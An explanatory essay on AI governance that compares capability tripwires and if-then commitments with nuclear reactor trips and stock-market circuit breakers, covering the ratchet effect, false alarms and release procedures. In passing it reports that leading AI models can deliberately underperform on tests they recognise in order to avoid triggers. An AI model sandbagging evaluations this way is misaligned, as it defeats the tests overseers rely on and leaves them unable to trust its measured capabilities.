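# Automatic tightening and discretionary loosening in AI governance

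## How the design works and the case for it

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay building or deploying it until certain protections are in place. The promise can be made before any such model exists. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, worked through an example in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. In his example, the capability is coaching someone through the production and release of a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model has this capability if its coaching would give a malicious person with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance of success, say more than 10%, using perhaps $50,000 and six months. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get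 such help from it. The developer must also keep the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Until it can do both, it should not deploy the model or even store it.

Engineers and legislators used rules of this kind long before anyone applied them to AI. The trigger is the condition fixed in advance, here the ability to coach a weapon-maker. When a trigger is a described level of AI ability, people in the field call it a capability threshold or a tripwire. Tightening is automatic if the restriction takes effect once its trigger is met, without a new decision to impose it. Release means lifting the restriction, whether by decision, timer or measured condition. Loosening is discretionary if the restriction ends only after a named person or body decides to end it.

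A latch keeps a restriction in place after the condition that triggered it has ended. A household circuit breaker, for example, stays open after the short circuit is over, until somebody pushes the switch back. The OPC Foundation's *3.1.13 LatchingAlarm*, an entry in a standard for industrial software, defines a latching alarm as one that stays on after the process returns to normal and that an operator has to reset. A thermostat has no latch, so the heating goes off when the room is warm and comes back on when it cools.

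Even when a company's policy tightens automatically, someone has to run the test, read the result and tell the people in charge. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy of the AI company Magic that makes engineers responsible for telling the leadership and the board immediately when a model passes set scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. If Magic has no adequate tests for dangerous capabilities by then, it will "halt further model development until our dangerous capability evaluations are ready". Magic decided on this halt in advance, but it still relies on an engineer to report the scores.

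Tightening and release can each be automatic or discretionary, which gives four combinations.

| | Release by timer or measured condition | Release by decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tightening | A trading halt that ends after a set number of minutes | A household circuit breaker; Karnofsky's weapons commitment |
| Discretionary tightening | An emergency order that lapses on a fixed date | A regulator withdraws a drug and may later readmit it |

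The practical difference is who has to act. When an emergency order expires on a set date, the people who want the restriction must win it again, whereas after a circuit breaker trips, the people who want the power on must reset it. Automatic tightening with discretionary loosening works like the breaker. It needs a justification because restrictions stay in place unless someone decides to lift them.

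### When to restrict

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for when a precaution is worth taking. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a note for users of European weather forecasts, includes the example of a governor who must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city ahead of a possible hurricane. Evacuating costs C, and a hurricane that hits the unprepared city costs L. If the probability of the hurricane is p, the expected loss from doing nothing is p × L, so the governor should evacuate when p × L is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/L.

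If a restriction loses 1 unit of value and the harm it would prevent is 100 units, restricting is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1%. At exactly 1%, an average of 99 in every 100 restrictions would be unnecessary, and the policy would still break even.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses the same calculation as a test for choosing triggers. The protections should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the lost benefits of a delayed or restricted model. Karnofsky looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. Reducing the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $1 billion, which gives an idea of how much protection and delay such a threat could justify.

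The 100-to-1 ratio between the two losses explains why the threshold for restricting is a 1% chance of harm rather than 50%, but the same threshold applies to lifting a restriction. If the chance of harm was 3% last month and is 0.4% today, keeping the restriction loses 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.4, so it should be lifted. The ratio doesn't justify making release harder than restriction, for example by requiring a committee or a six-month wait, so such requirements need some further reason.

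### Why release might need a harder procedure

One argument for the design rests on the limits of current tests. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) points out that current evaluations can sometimes show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one. A model that fails at a task in testing may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training.

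A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a test catches half of all dangerous systems and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, and the chance of danger beforehand is 0.5%. One alarm raises that chance to about 11%. A clean retest lowers it only to 6%, a second to 3.2%, a third to 1.6%, and a fourth to below 1%. With the threshold fixed at 1%, one bad result is enough to tighten, but four good ones are needed to loosen. The calculation also understates the number of retests needed, because it treats them as independent. A tester who missed a capability by using the wrong prompt will probably miss it again with the same prompt.

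AI also differs from the weather in that a storm passes, while a model that could coach a weapon-maker yesterday can still do it today. Lifting a restriction therefore has to depend on the safeguards, and no instrument can measure whether those are good enough. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky suggests a "red team", a group that tries to break the safeguards and certifies them only if it fails. That takes judgement about how hard the team tried and what it might have missed. This seems the most solid argument for putting a person in charge of lifting restrictions, and it doesn't depend on the size of the harm.

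A more familiar argument for automatic tightening is speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* considers a future in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, and predicts "an unprecedentedly rapid series of decisions" about training and deployment. Legislatures do not work that fast. An essay in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, guesses that a law might take another 24 months after a model crosses the tripwire. This favours settling the restriction beforehand. The argument bears only indirectly on release. A late restriction may cause a loss of 100 at once, while a late release causes a loss of 1 a month, so release is less urgent, though the monthly losses still add up.

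Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that a government which makes the best available choice at every moment can do worse than one that follows a fixed rule. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out. Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there, but once the houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. The government can say that it will build no levees, but people who understand how governments decide will build houses anyway, and the government will then protect them.

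In the formal version, people make a choice x₁ today that depends partly on the policy π₂ they expect tomorrow. When tomorrow comes, the policymaker takes x₁ as given and picks the π₂ that looks best, ignoring how expectations of π₂ influenced x₁. An optimal plan would have counted that influence. The problem arises because no mechanism makes the later policymaker take it into account. Kydland and Prescott are explicit that short-sightedness is not the cause, since the policymaker does consider the whole future.

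Their subject was economic policy, but the flood plain example applies rather well to AI. If everyone in a company expects the leadership to approve a finished model because the money is spent and a competitor is close, nobody has much reason to pay for safeguards in advance. If they expect the restriction to be enforced, the safeguards are worth building early. Karnofsky hopes developers will respond this way, forecasting when a capability will arrive and hiring security staff to be ready for it. The essay in Transformer argues that companies will ignore their promises under competitive pressure if nobody holds them to those promises.

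Discretionary loosening gives leadership back the discretion that automatic tightening took away. The leaders who could not be trusted to impose a restriction in March decide whether to lift it in April, with the same money spent and the same competitor close behind. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning favours a rule for both tightening and loosening, or at least leaving the decision to loosen to a body with no stake in the launch.

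Designers of these schemes appeal most readily to irreversible harm. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, uses this argument to justify shrinking an agent's permissions automatically while requiring human review to widen them. The classic treatment is a 1974 model by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which Fisher briefly restates in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997). A landowner must choose whether to develop a tract now or wait one period. Development is permanent, and by the second period the owner will know what the land is worth developed and undeveloped.

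Suppose developed land will be worth 6 in the second period, and wild land either 10 or 0 with equal odds. An owner who compares only the averages, 6 and 5, will develop now. An owner who waits can keep the land wild if it turns out to be worth 10 and develop it if not, for an average of 8. That is 2 more than developing now would give in the second period, so developing now makes sense only if it earns more than 2 in the first. Economists call this difference quasi-option value. It equals E[max] − max E, the expected value of choosing after learning what the land is worth minus the expected value of the best choice made beforehand, and it is never negative.

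This argument supports a latch only within two limits. First, in Fisher's own account, the option to wait has value only because the owner learns something by waiting. The argument therefore supports holding a model back for six months while a team studies it, but not while it sits in a queue. Second, the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs can also be irreversible. A treatment for a neglected disease that arrives two years late does not help the people who died in the meantime, and a latch causes the same kind of loss whenever the restricted system would have done some good.

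The last argument for making loosening harder than tightening is that it prevents repeated switching. If the measured risk hovers around 1%, a rule with a single threshold will restrict and release over and over, and each change is disruptive. Alarm designers solved this problem long ago. *Deadband in AlarmWorX64 Server*, ICONICS's documentation for its industrial alarm software, describes a high alarm that sounds at the limit but stops only after the reading falls some distance below it. Dixit (1989) found the same pattern in firms entering and leaving a market. A firm enters when the price is higher than its running cost plus the interest on the cost of entry, and leaves when the price is lower than its running cost minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between those two prices, it stays in or out as before. The gap is significant even when the costs of switching are small. This supports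 tightening a safety rule at 1% and loosening it at, say, 0.5%, but it does not support having a committee decide when to loosen, since software can apply two thresholds as easily as one.

### How restrictions pile up

A drawback of this design is the ratchet effect, in which restrictions build up because they are easier to tighten than to loosen. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because false alarms, in which a trigger fires without the danger it is meant to detect, are enough to cause it.

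A perfectly safe system, tested once a month with a test that wrongly reports danger 2% of the time, runs for an average of 50 months before a false alarm. If the alarm triggers restrictions that take six months to lift, each cycle lasts an average of 56 months, and the system spends 6/56 of its life, or about 11%, under restriction. Many people would accept that in exchange for protection against a catastrophe.

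Suppose the system instead has ten independent tests, each with the same 2% monthly chance of a false alarm as the original, and an alarm from any of them restricts the whole system. The chance of a month without a false alarm is 0.98 to the tenth power, or 82%, so one occurs after about five and a half months on average. If testing stops during the six-month restriction that follows and a single review clears everything, the share of time under restriction rises to about 52%. If the other tests continue and every alarm needs its own six-month review, the share is about 68%.

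Without any release, the share approaches 100%. A single test has a 70% chance of shutting down the safe system within five years, and ten tests together have a 91% chance of doing so within one year.

The decision rule should therefore count the time to release as part of the burden of restriction. Suppose the harm is 100 times as bad as a month of restriction, and the test catches every real danger but keeps its 2% false-alarm rate. If each alarm leads to one month of restriction, the test is worth using when the monthly chance of danger is above roughly 1 in 5,000. If each alarm leads to six months, the chance has to be above roughly 1 in 800. For a monthly chance between those two figures, the trigger does more good than harm with a one-month review and more harm than good with a six-month review.

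The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the alarm is for. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) works through a month of daily warnings about a hazard that strikes one day in thirty, where precaution costs a tenth of the loss. Average losses were lowest when the alarm sounded on 8% of the safe days, while losses in the worst months were lowest at 23%. For very rare hazards the two aims diverge further, and warnings reduce the average loss only if they come much less often than the hazard. (That result assumes a ceiling on the harm, which some people would dispute in the case of AI.) Someone mainly concerned with avoiding ruin can therefore sensibly accept frequent false alarms, but should care a good deal about how quickly they clear.

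### The AI version

Karnofsky dates the AI version of the design to 2023. That year he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to define policies that link capability thresholds to protections and to argue for them in public. These policies are now generally called safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. By the time of Karnofsky's first paper, Google DeepMind also had one, and sixteen companies had announced plans to write one.

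Part of the appeal was that people who thought dangerous models were a year away and people who thought they would never come could sign the same commitment, because the second group expected to have to do little more than the testing. Karnofsky also saw that developers could not wait for certainty, and proposed a buffer under which protections come due when tests suggest a capability is near. The December paper added "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passes might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test is left that could show this, so Karnofsky argues that developers should assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

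Karnofsky acknowledges in his Carnegie Endowment paper that voluntary commitments alone are unlikely to keep risks low, and that it will probably never be possible to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He also concedes that the approach suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that accumulate through many small incidents.

Bengio and colleagues had already used the phrase "if-then" commitments for a stopgap until regulation was ready. Under the regulation they proposed, strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advanced rapidly, and "if progress slows, the requirements relax accordingly". This automatic loosening directly addresses the ratchet problem, and it was proposed by people who are very worried about AI. In the same paper, they also put the burden of proof on developers and call for governments to be able to halt dangerous systems until adequate protections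 are ready. These demands are compatible if the general level of regulation follows the pace of progress while each dangerous model remains restricted until it is individually cleared. The general rules and the model-specific restrictions have to be kept separate because slower progress in the field doesn't make an existing model safer.

The paper does not specify how to measure a slowdown. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an index that could serve this purpose, borrowing from rules that make banks hold more capital in a boom. The index would track how fast the leading developers' systems are growing in computing power, autonomy and reach. Safeguards would tighten during a surge and ease in calmer periods. A public coordinator would have to respond openly to the index but would make the final decision. One alarming test result could still tighten controls immediately,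 even if the index had not yet risen.

Mehta prefers a trailing index to a single sharp line partly because sharp lines encourage gaming, which means changing the measurement, or behaviour near the threshold, so that the trigger does not fire even though the danger is present. A developer could do this by testing its model half-heartedly. The model itself may also do it unprompted, and Mehta cites evidence that leading models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

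Those bound by a trigger can also try to rewrite the rule, openly or without notice, by changing the trigger or its consequence so that it no longer binds. Even settled regimes can be rewritten. According to Mehta, the American framework for designating financial institutions as systemically important was tighter after 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly undo that change.

Some commitments include an escape clause that lets the bound party set the commitment aside in stated circumstances. Karnofsky suggests one in his first paper for the case where a developer outside the scheme is close to building something more capable. The obvious worry is that the company under pressure also judges how close its rival is. METR tries to make such a clause embarrassing to use. Its draft, which the Carnegie Endowment paper reproduces, would require the company to tell its employees, its board and the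 authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

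## Nuclear reactor trips and emergency stops

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid shutdown of a nuclear chain reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. Operators can trip a reactor by hand, but a protection system also does it automatically when the power, pressure, temperature or water level passes a preset limit. The trip takes seconds and requires no approval, but people must decide whether to restart the reactor.

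In many reactors, including the two at the Salem plant in New Jersey, electric power holds the control rods above the core. The current passes through two circuit breakers in series, so if either one opens, the rods lose power and fall. They are fully inserted within a few seconds, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11*. A power failure also drops the rods, so it shuts the reactor down instead of leaving it unprotected.

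### Voting among sensors

A sensor that sticks at a normal reading misses a real danger, and one that jumps to a high reading causes a false alarm. Designers therefore measure each quantity through several channels and require a set number of them to agree before the reactor trips automatically. *RPS/SSPS*, a set of study notes on Salem's protection system, lists a trip at 109% of rated power if two of four channels agree. An operator can trip the reactor manually with either of two switches.

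Suppose the channels fail independently, and each has a 1% chance (q) of missing a danger when one occurs and a 1% chance (f) of raising a false alarm when none does.

| | One out of two | Two out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Trips when | Either channel alarms | At least two channels alarm |
| Missed trip | q², or 1 in 10,000 | 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴, or about 1 in 250,000 |
| False trip | 2f − f², or about 1 in 50 | 6f²(1 − f)² + 4f³(1 − f) + f⁴, or about 1 in 1,700 |

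Compared with a pair of sensors, two-out-of-four voting reduces missed trips by a factor of about 25 and false trips by a factor of about 34. The usual trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers applies to a fixed number of sensors, so an owner who buys two more can reduce both. Four channels also make repairs easier. With one out of service, the other three can vote two-out-of-three and will miss about one danger in 3,400, whereas a pair that loses a channel has only one sensor left.

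These protections depend on redundant channels being independent of each other. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, requires a safety system to be able to act despite any single failure within it. The NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) warns that one programming error could defeat several redundant channels at once.

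Mechanical parts have the same problem. The NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a risk analysis of two events at Salem, puts the chance that one trip breaker fails to open at 0.15%. If one fails, the chance that the other does too is 19%, since the same dirt or bad maintenance may have affected both. Both would therefore fail about once in 3,500 attempts, compared with about once in 440,000 if their failures were independent.

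### Resetting and restarting

The main American standard for these systems is IEEE 603, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. Clause 5.2 requires a protective action that has started to run to completion, and only deliberate operator action can return the system to normal. NRC reviewers check the circuit diagrams for "seal-in" features, which keep the action going. The older standard, IEEE 279, had the same rule on completion, and the Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* applied it to actions that operators start by hand.

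The latch applies to the trip as a whole, not to each sensor. At Salem, a channel's trip signal cleared by itself when the reading returned to normal, but a completed trip locked in. When engineers voted on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603, some asked whether the rule would prevent automatic actions such as turning off a pump that was no longer needed. The drafters replied that control of the equipment can be automatic, but the return to normal requires an operator.

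A similar rule applies to factory machines. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, resetting the stop must not itself restart the machine, since somebody may still have a hand in it. *About emergency stops*, a section of an industrial robot's manual, explains that the stop lasts until somebody intentionally releases the device that started it, and that releasing the device only permits a restart.

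A related standard, ISO 13849-1, covers stops triggered by a safeguard, such as an opened gate. According to *Manual reset function*, a forum post quoting clause 5.2.2 of the standard, a manual reset must have its own hand-operated device, work only if all the safety functions are working, and not set anything in motion. PLCnext, a guide to industrial control software, adds that the reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, so taping the button down does not cause a reset.

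### Salem, February 1983

Salem had earlier warnings. In August 1982, a trip breaker at Unit 2 failed a routine test. On 6 January 1983, one of Unit 2's two breakers failed to open during a real trip, and the reactor shut down only because the other one worked. The owner, Public Service Electric and Gas, cleaned and lubricated the part responsible at both units. The NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) says that the paperwork listed this job as unrelated to safety, so the quality-assurance department was not involved, and that the work did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. Nobody had done any preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed.

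The part was the undervoltage trip attachment, a small latch mechanism that opens the breaker when its voltage disappears. Automatic trips relied on it alone. A manual trip also energised a separate coil, the shunt trip, which opens the same breaker.

On 20 February, both breakers at Unit 1 worked. On 22 February, operators starting the reactor had reached 20% power when they lost part of the electrical supply, and the water level in the steam generators began to fall rapidly. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. At almost the same moment, the protection system sent an automatic trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The manual trip worked about three seconds later.

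To the control room operators, it looked as if they had shut the reactor down themselves. The company's staff overlooked the failure of the automatic trip when they investigated why the operators had tripped the reactor. A computer printout recorded the whole sequence, but the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing trips, and the company restarted the reactor without anyone noticing what the printout showed.

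On 25 February, at 12% power, the water level fell too low again, and again neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand after 25 seconds. Their panels showed that the protection system had called for a trip, but the NRC found that they "neither understood nor trusted the indications". They took about half an hour to realise that the system had failed. Their distrust had some basis, because later tests showed that a signal lasting less than 10 milliseconds could set off the alarm without fully starting a trip. The company did not re-examine the printout and discover the failure of 22 February until NRC staff arrived the next day and asked questions.

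The NRC commissioners concluded that the events posed no serious threat to the public, because the operators had shut the reactor down both times, but they still considered the failures a serious safety concern. The later risk analysis estimates the chance of core damage at 0.23% for each event, or about 1 in 220 for the two together. It assumes a 10% chance that the operators would fail to step in, and it uses a model that may be too pessimistic for a reactor running at such low power.

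The latch worked on 22 February, keeping the reactor off until people chose to start it, but their decision was the weak point. They needed to know that the water level was under control and that the protection system would work next time, and their own files contained evidence that it would not. Requiring a human decision was no better than an automatic release that waited only for the water level to recover, because nobody had told the people deciding what to check.

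### What the regulator required

The NRC would not let Salem restart until the company had dealt with a long list of faults, and the agency's restart evaluation came more than six weeks after the second failure. One dispute was over how to test replacement latch mechanisms. An earlier company document would have allowed a mechanism to fail during testing if it then passed a longer series. The NRC staff agreed with their consultant that a single failure should rule a mechanism out, however many successes followed. Both breakers had worked two days before they failed, which supports the staff's view. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are similar, because one test that finds a capability outweighs many that do not.

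Salem also had to write a procedure for reviewing trips, which required two licensed supervisors to establish the cause and check that the equipment had worked as designed. If both points were clear, the operations manager could authorise a restart. If not, a plant committee had to review an investigation, and the general manager decided whether to restart. The NRC staff doubted that the supervisors could read the computer printouts well enough, so the company agreed to have an instruments specialist read them before every restart.

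An NRC task force then studied what Salem implied for other plants and published its findings as NUREG-1000. On 8 July 1983, the agency sent every operator of a reactor NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), also known as Generic Letter 83-28. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", a disturbance in which the reactor should trip and doesn't.) Before restarting after an unscheduled shutdown, operators had to make sure they fully understood its cause and how their safety equipment had responded. Other requirements covered the classification of safety equipment, tests after maintenance, and the trip system itself. Automatic trip signals would now operate the shunt coil as well as the latch mechanism that had failed.

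Operators had 120 days to report under oath how far they complied with the letter's requirements. They could decline a requirement if they gave the regulator a safety reason.

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* gives the guidelines the agency used to judge new procedures for reviewing trips. Before a restart, the review team should have found the root cause and the sequence of events, corrected the cause, confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits, and uncovered no new safety concern. A plant manager who holds or has held a senior operator's licence leads the team, and a second member has engineering training. Either of them can keep the reactor off until a wider committee has reviewed the trip, but both must agree to restart it without that review.

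The operations manager at Salem still made the final decision to restart, and worked for the company that lost money while the reactor was off. Kydland and Prescott's reasoning would favour giving that decision to an outsider. For ordinary trips, the NRC instead approved the procedure and required the plant to preserve the evidence so that an independent investigator could check the decision later. A member of the public petitioned for a formal rule against restarting before the cause of a trip was known. Public Service Company of Colorado (1986), a utility, replied that the NRC and the industry had already done enough.

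In an NRC meeting record, W. Kerr points out that the task force had blamed poor maintenance and poor management, and asks why its main fix was an additional trip system of a different kind. The question is fair, but a different kind of system can protect against mistakes that managers have not yet made, as the shunt coil did at Salem.

### Have trips paralysed the industry?

Trips were frequent in 1983. Salem's Unit 1 had trip signals on 20, 22 and 25 February. In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor had several unplanned automatic trips a year, but since the late 1990s the average has been below one. Over the same period, the output of American reactors rose from less than 60% of what they could produce running continuously to around 90%. The rise had several causes, including shorter refuelling stops, but output would probably not have risen so much if automatic shutdowns had brought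 the industry to a halt.

The main reason is that reactors are usually allowed to restart soon after a trip. If each trip keeps a reactor off for two days, five trips a year keep it off 2.7% of the time, and one trip about 0.5%. The six-month reviews in the earlier ratchet example took up 11% of the time, even though there were far fewer false alarms.

Trips are still expensive. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that is off for two days loses 48,000 megawatt-hours of electricity, worth about $1.9 million at an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, not counting any repairs. Trips can also wear out the protection equipment. The NRC staff thought that wear from frequent use was the most probable cause of the breaker failures at Salem, and that lack of maintenance made it worse. A system that trips too often may therefore become less likely to trip when needed.

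The expense of a trip gives owners a good reason to eliminate false alarms. Control of feedwater, the water supplied to the steam generators, had been a leading source of trips, so owners improved it. They also replaced parts whose failure could trip a reactor unnecessarily. Post-trip reviews help too, because a plant that has to find and correct the cause of each trip is less likely to have the same one again.

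An owner could also have fewer trips by raising the limits, but at Salem the limits for trips such as high power are in the Technical Specifications, which are part of the plant's licence. If operators need to switch off a protection, designers can restrict when they do so. In the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, which describes a newer Westinghouse reactor, operators can block certain emergency signals during startup and cooldown, but only while the pressure is below a set level. The block ends automatically when the pressure rises above that level again. Operators have discretion to loosen the protection, but nobody has to remember to turn it back on.

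The ratchet is easier to see in nuclear regulation than in the reactors themselves. The NRC estimated that the requirements it introduced after Salem would take the industry 50,233 hours of work a year. In October 1992, after nine years, it dropped two of them, the life testing of breakers and their periodic replacement, as no longer necessary. A separate regulation, the Backfit Rule, works against this build-up by requiring the NRC to justify most new requirements for existing plants.

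### Why the design suits reactors

Reactor trips depend on quantities that instruments can measure directly, such as pressure and water level. Engineers know roughly how these behave in an accident, so they can set limits with some margin. Four sensors measuring the same pressure should agree, so a faulty one stands out. A false alarm is usually a fault that someone can find and repair within days, leaving little to dispute.

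Reactors have a known safe state. Once the control rods are in, the chain reaction stops, although the fuel continues to produce heat and needs cooling for a long time afterwards. Stopping the emergency pumps that supply this cooling can be dangerous, as can stopping some robots. The pumps have their own protective devices, which turn them off to prevent damage, and some pumps then need a reset before they can run again. The NRC's *Issue 110 Equipment Protective Devices Engineered Safety Features* warns that unnecessary trips of such equipment can make it harder for operators to recover from an accident.

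Reactors also have a regulator outside the plant, and without one Salem would probably have taken longer to discover the failure of 22 February. After more serious problems, the NRC can take over the decision to restart. When Salem shut down again in the 1990s, it could not restart without the agency's approval, according to *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Outside control has weaknesses too, and an earlier GAO audit, *NRC's Restart Actions Appear Reasonable But Criteria Needed*, found that the agency had no set criteria for what it or a utility should do after such a shutdown.

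The regulator also controls the rules, so an owner who dislikes a trip requirement cannot rewrite it. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) shows how the rules normally change. The agency proposed replacing the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 in its regulations with the 2018 edition, published its reasons and gave the public until February 2026 to comment. The same notice mentions a much larger change, the re-examination of the NRC's requirements as a whole that the president ordered in May 2025.

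## Stock-market circuit breakers and money-fund gates

A market-wide circuit breaker halts trading in all shares when prices fall by a set amount. American exchanges adopted the first ones in October 1988, a year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost almost 23% in one day. The day after the crash, the markets came close to shutting down. Several options and futures exchanges suspended trading without coordinating, and traders heard rumours that clearing houses, the institutions that settle trades, had failed. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that trading would stop in a severe enough crisis whether or not anyone had planned for it, and recommended planned halts over "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

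Stock exchanges write the circuit-breaker rules, and the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves them. The current thresholds date from 2012 and are based on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

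### Reopening by the clock

*Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and advisers from large trading firms, explains how a halt works. A central data service calculates the three levels every morning and receives a new value of the index every second once trading opens at 9:30. When the index falls through a level, the service alerts the exchanges, which halt trading in more than 9,000 securities. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where people trade futures on the index, does not take the data feed and still halts trading by hand. During the halts of March 2020, its staff heard about each one on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute later. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts during those delays.

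After a 15-minute halt, the exchanges reopen each share with an auction. No official has to agree that the panic is over, and the index may still be 7% down. Circuit breakers therefore have only the automatic-tightening half of the design, because nobody has discretion over when the halt ends.

A measured condition would not work for ending a trading halt, because the index cannot recover while its shares aren't trading. Since October 2020, the CME has reopened its index futures five minutes before the shares, which gives traders some idea of where prices are heading. Waiting for somebody's approval would be possible but harmful. A reactor is fairly safe with its control rods in, but people who need cash cannot sell while a market is closed.

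The timer also prevents restrictions from accumulating. From October 1988 to the end of 2020, the market-wide breakers tripped on five days and halted trading for about two of the roughly 53,000 scheduled hours.

### Out-of-date thresholds in 1997

The first circuit breakers were set to halt trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. A government working group expected quarterly reviews to keep these triggers equivalent to falls of about 12% and 20%. The exchanges did not change the point values for more than eight years, while the Dow rose by an average of about 15% a year, so each trigger came to represent a smaller percentage fall.

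| Date | Triggers | Equivalent fall in the Dow |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 points | 12% and 19% |
| July 1996 | 250 and 400 points | 4.5% and 7% |
| January 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 5.4% and 8.5% |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 and 550 points | 4.5% and 7.1% |

Nobody had decided to make the rule so much stricter. The SEC had been worried about the tightening since 1995, and it urged the exchanges to raise the triggers when it approved shorter halts in July 1996 and again that October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers*, it wanted halts only for declines "of historic proportions", when a fall of 4.1% would have been enough to cause one. The exchanges raised the triggers early in 1997 but kept setting them in points, and within nine months the Dow's rise had offset most of the increase.

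On 27 October 1997, fears about financial turmoil in Asia sent American shares down. At 2:36 p.m. the Dow's fall reached the 350-point trigger, and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the fall had reached the 550-point trigger, which closed the market half an hour early. The next morning prices fell another 2.6% before recovering, and the Dow finished the day up 4.7%.

The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) draws on interviews with traders at the most active firms, all of whom thought the first trigger was too low. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 other days since 1945. Trading was orderly before the first halt, and most firms had their traders wait for it to end. The early close was more harmful. One firm lost over $1 million because it could not close an options position in time, and the losses could have been severe on a day when many options expired. Both halts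 were false alarms, since the markets had been working efficiently and were not about to break down, according to the SEC's 1998 testimony.

The chairman of the New York Stock Exchange, Richard Grasso, conceded within days that the triggers might be too tight, the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported. That embarrassing afternoon led the exchanges to replace them with falls of 10%, 20% and 30% by April 1998, less than six months later. Two years of warnings from the regulator had led only to a partial fix.

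Percentage triggers scale with a rising index, but someone still has to choose the percentages. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9%, short of the 10% trigger, and recovered within minutes. Regulators and exchanges then settled on the present levels. The MWCB Working Group describes this history as a pendulum swinging between wide and narrow triggers.

### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker can also make prices more likely to reach the threshold that triggers it. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling pushes prices towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

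Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed that a circuit breaker can lead some traders to sell earlier than they otherwise would, because they might not be able to trade later. This can make prices more variable and exaggerate their movements. If the halt covers two markets, some traders move from the larger to the smaller, and prices in the smaller one also become more variable.

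Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found a similar effect in a model with no panic at all. It has two kinds of investor, who disagree about how fast a company's dividends will grow. While the market is open, the share price depends on what each kind thinks the share is worth and on how much of the total wealth each kind owns. In the simplest case, their solution amounts to

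1/P = w₁/P₁ + w₂/P₂,

where P₁ and P₂ are the prices that would hold if everyone were an optimist or everyone a pessimist, and w₁ and w₂ are the two groups' shares of the wealth. If the optimists' price is 100, the pessimists' is 80, and the optimists own 90% of the wealth, the share trades at about 97.6.

Now suppose the market is about to close. The optimists have borrowed money to buy extra shares, which is reasonable as long as they can sell some whenever the price falls. Once the market closes they cannot sell, and a bad enough dividend would leave them unable to repay. They therefore have to sell shares to clear their debts before the closure. The pessimists must buy those shares, and they will pay only 80. The price then depends entirely on the pessimists, even though they own only a tenth of the wealth.

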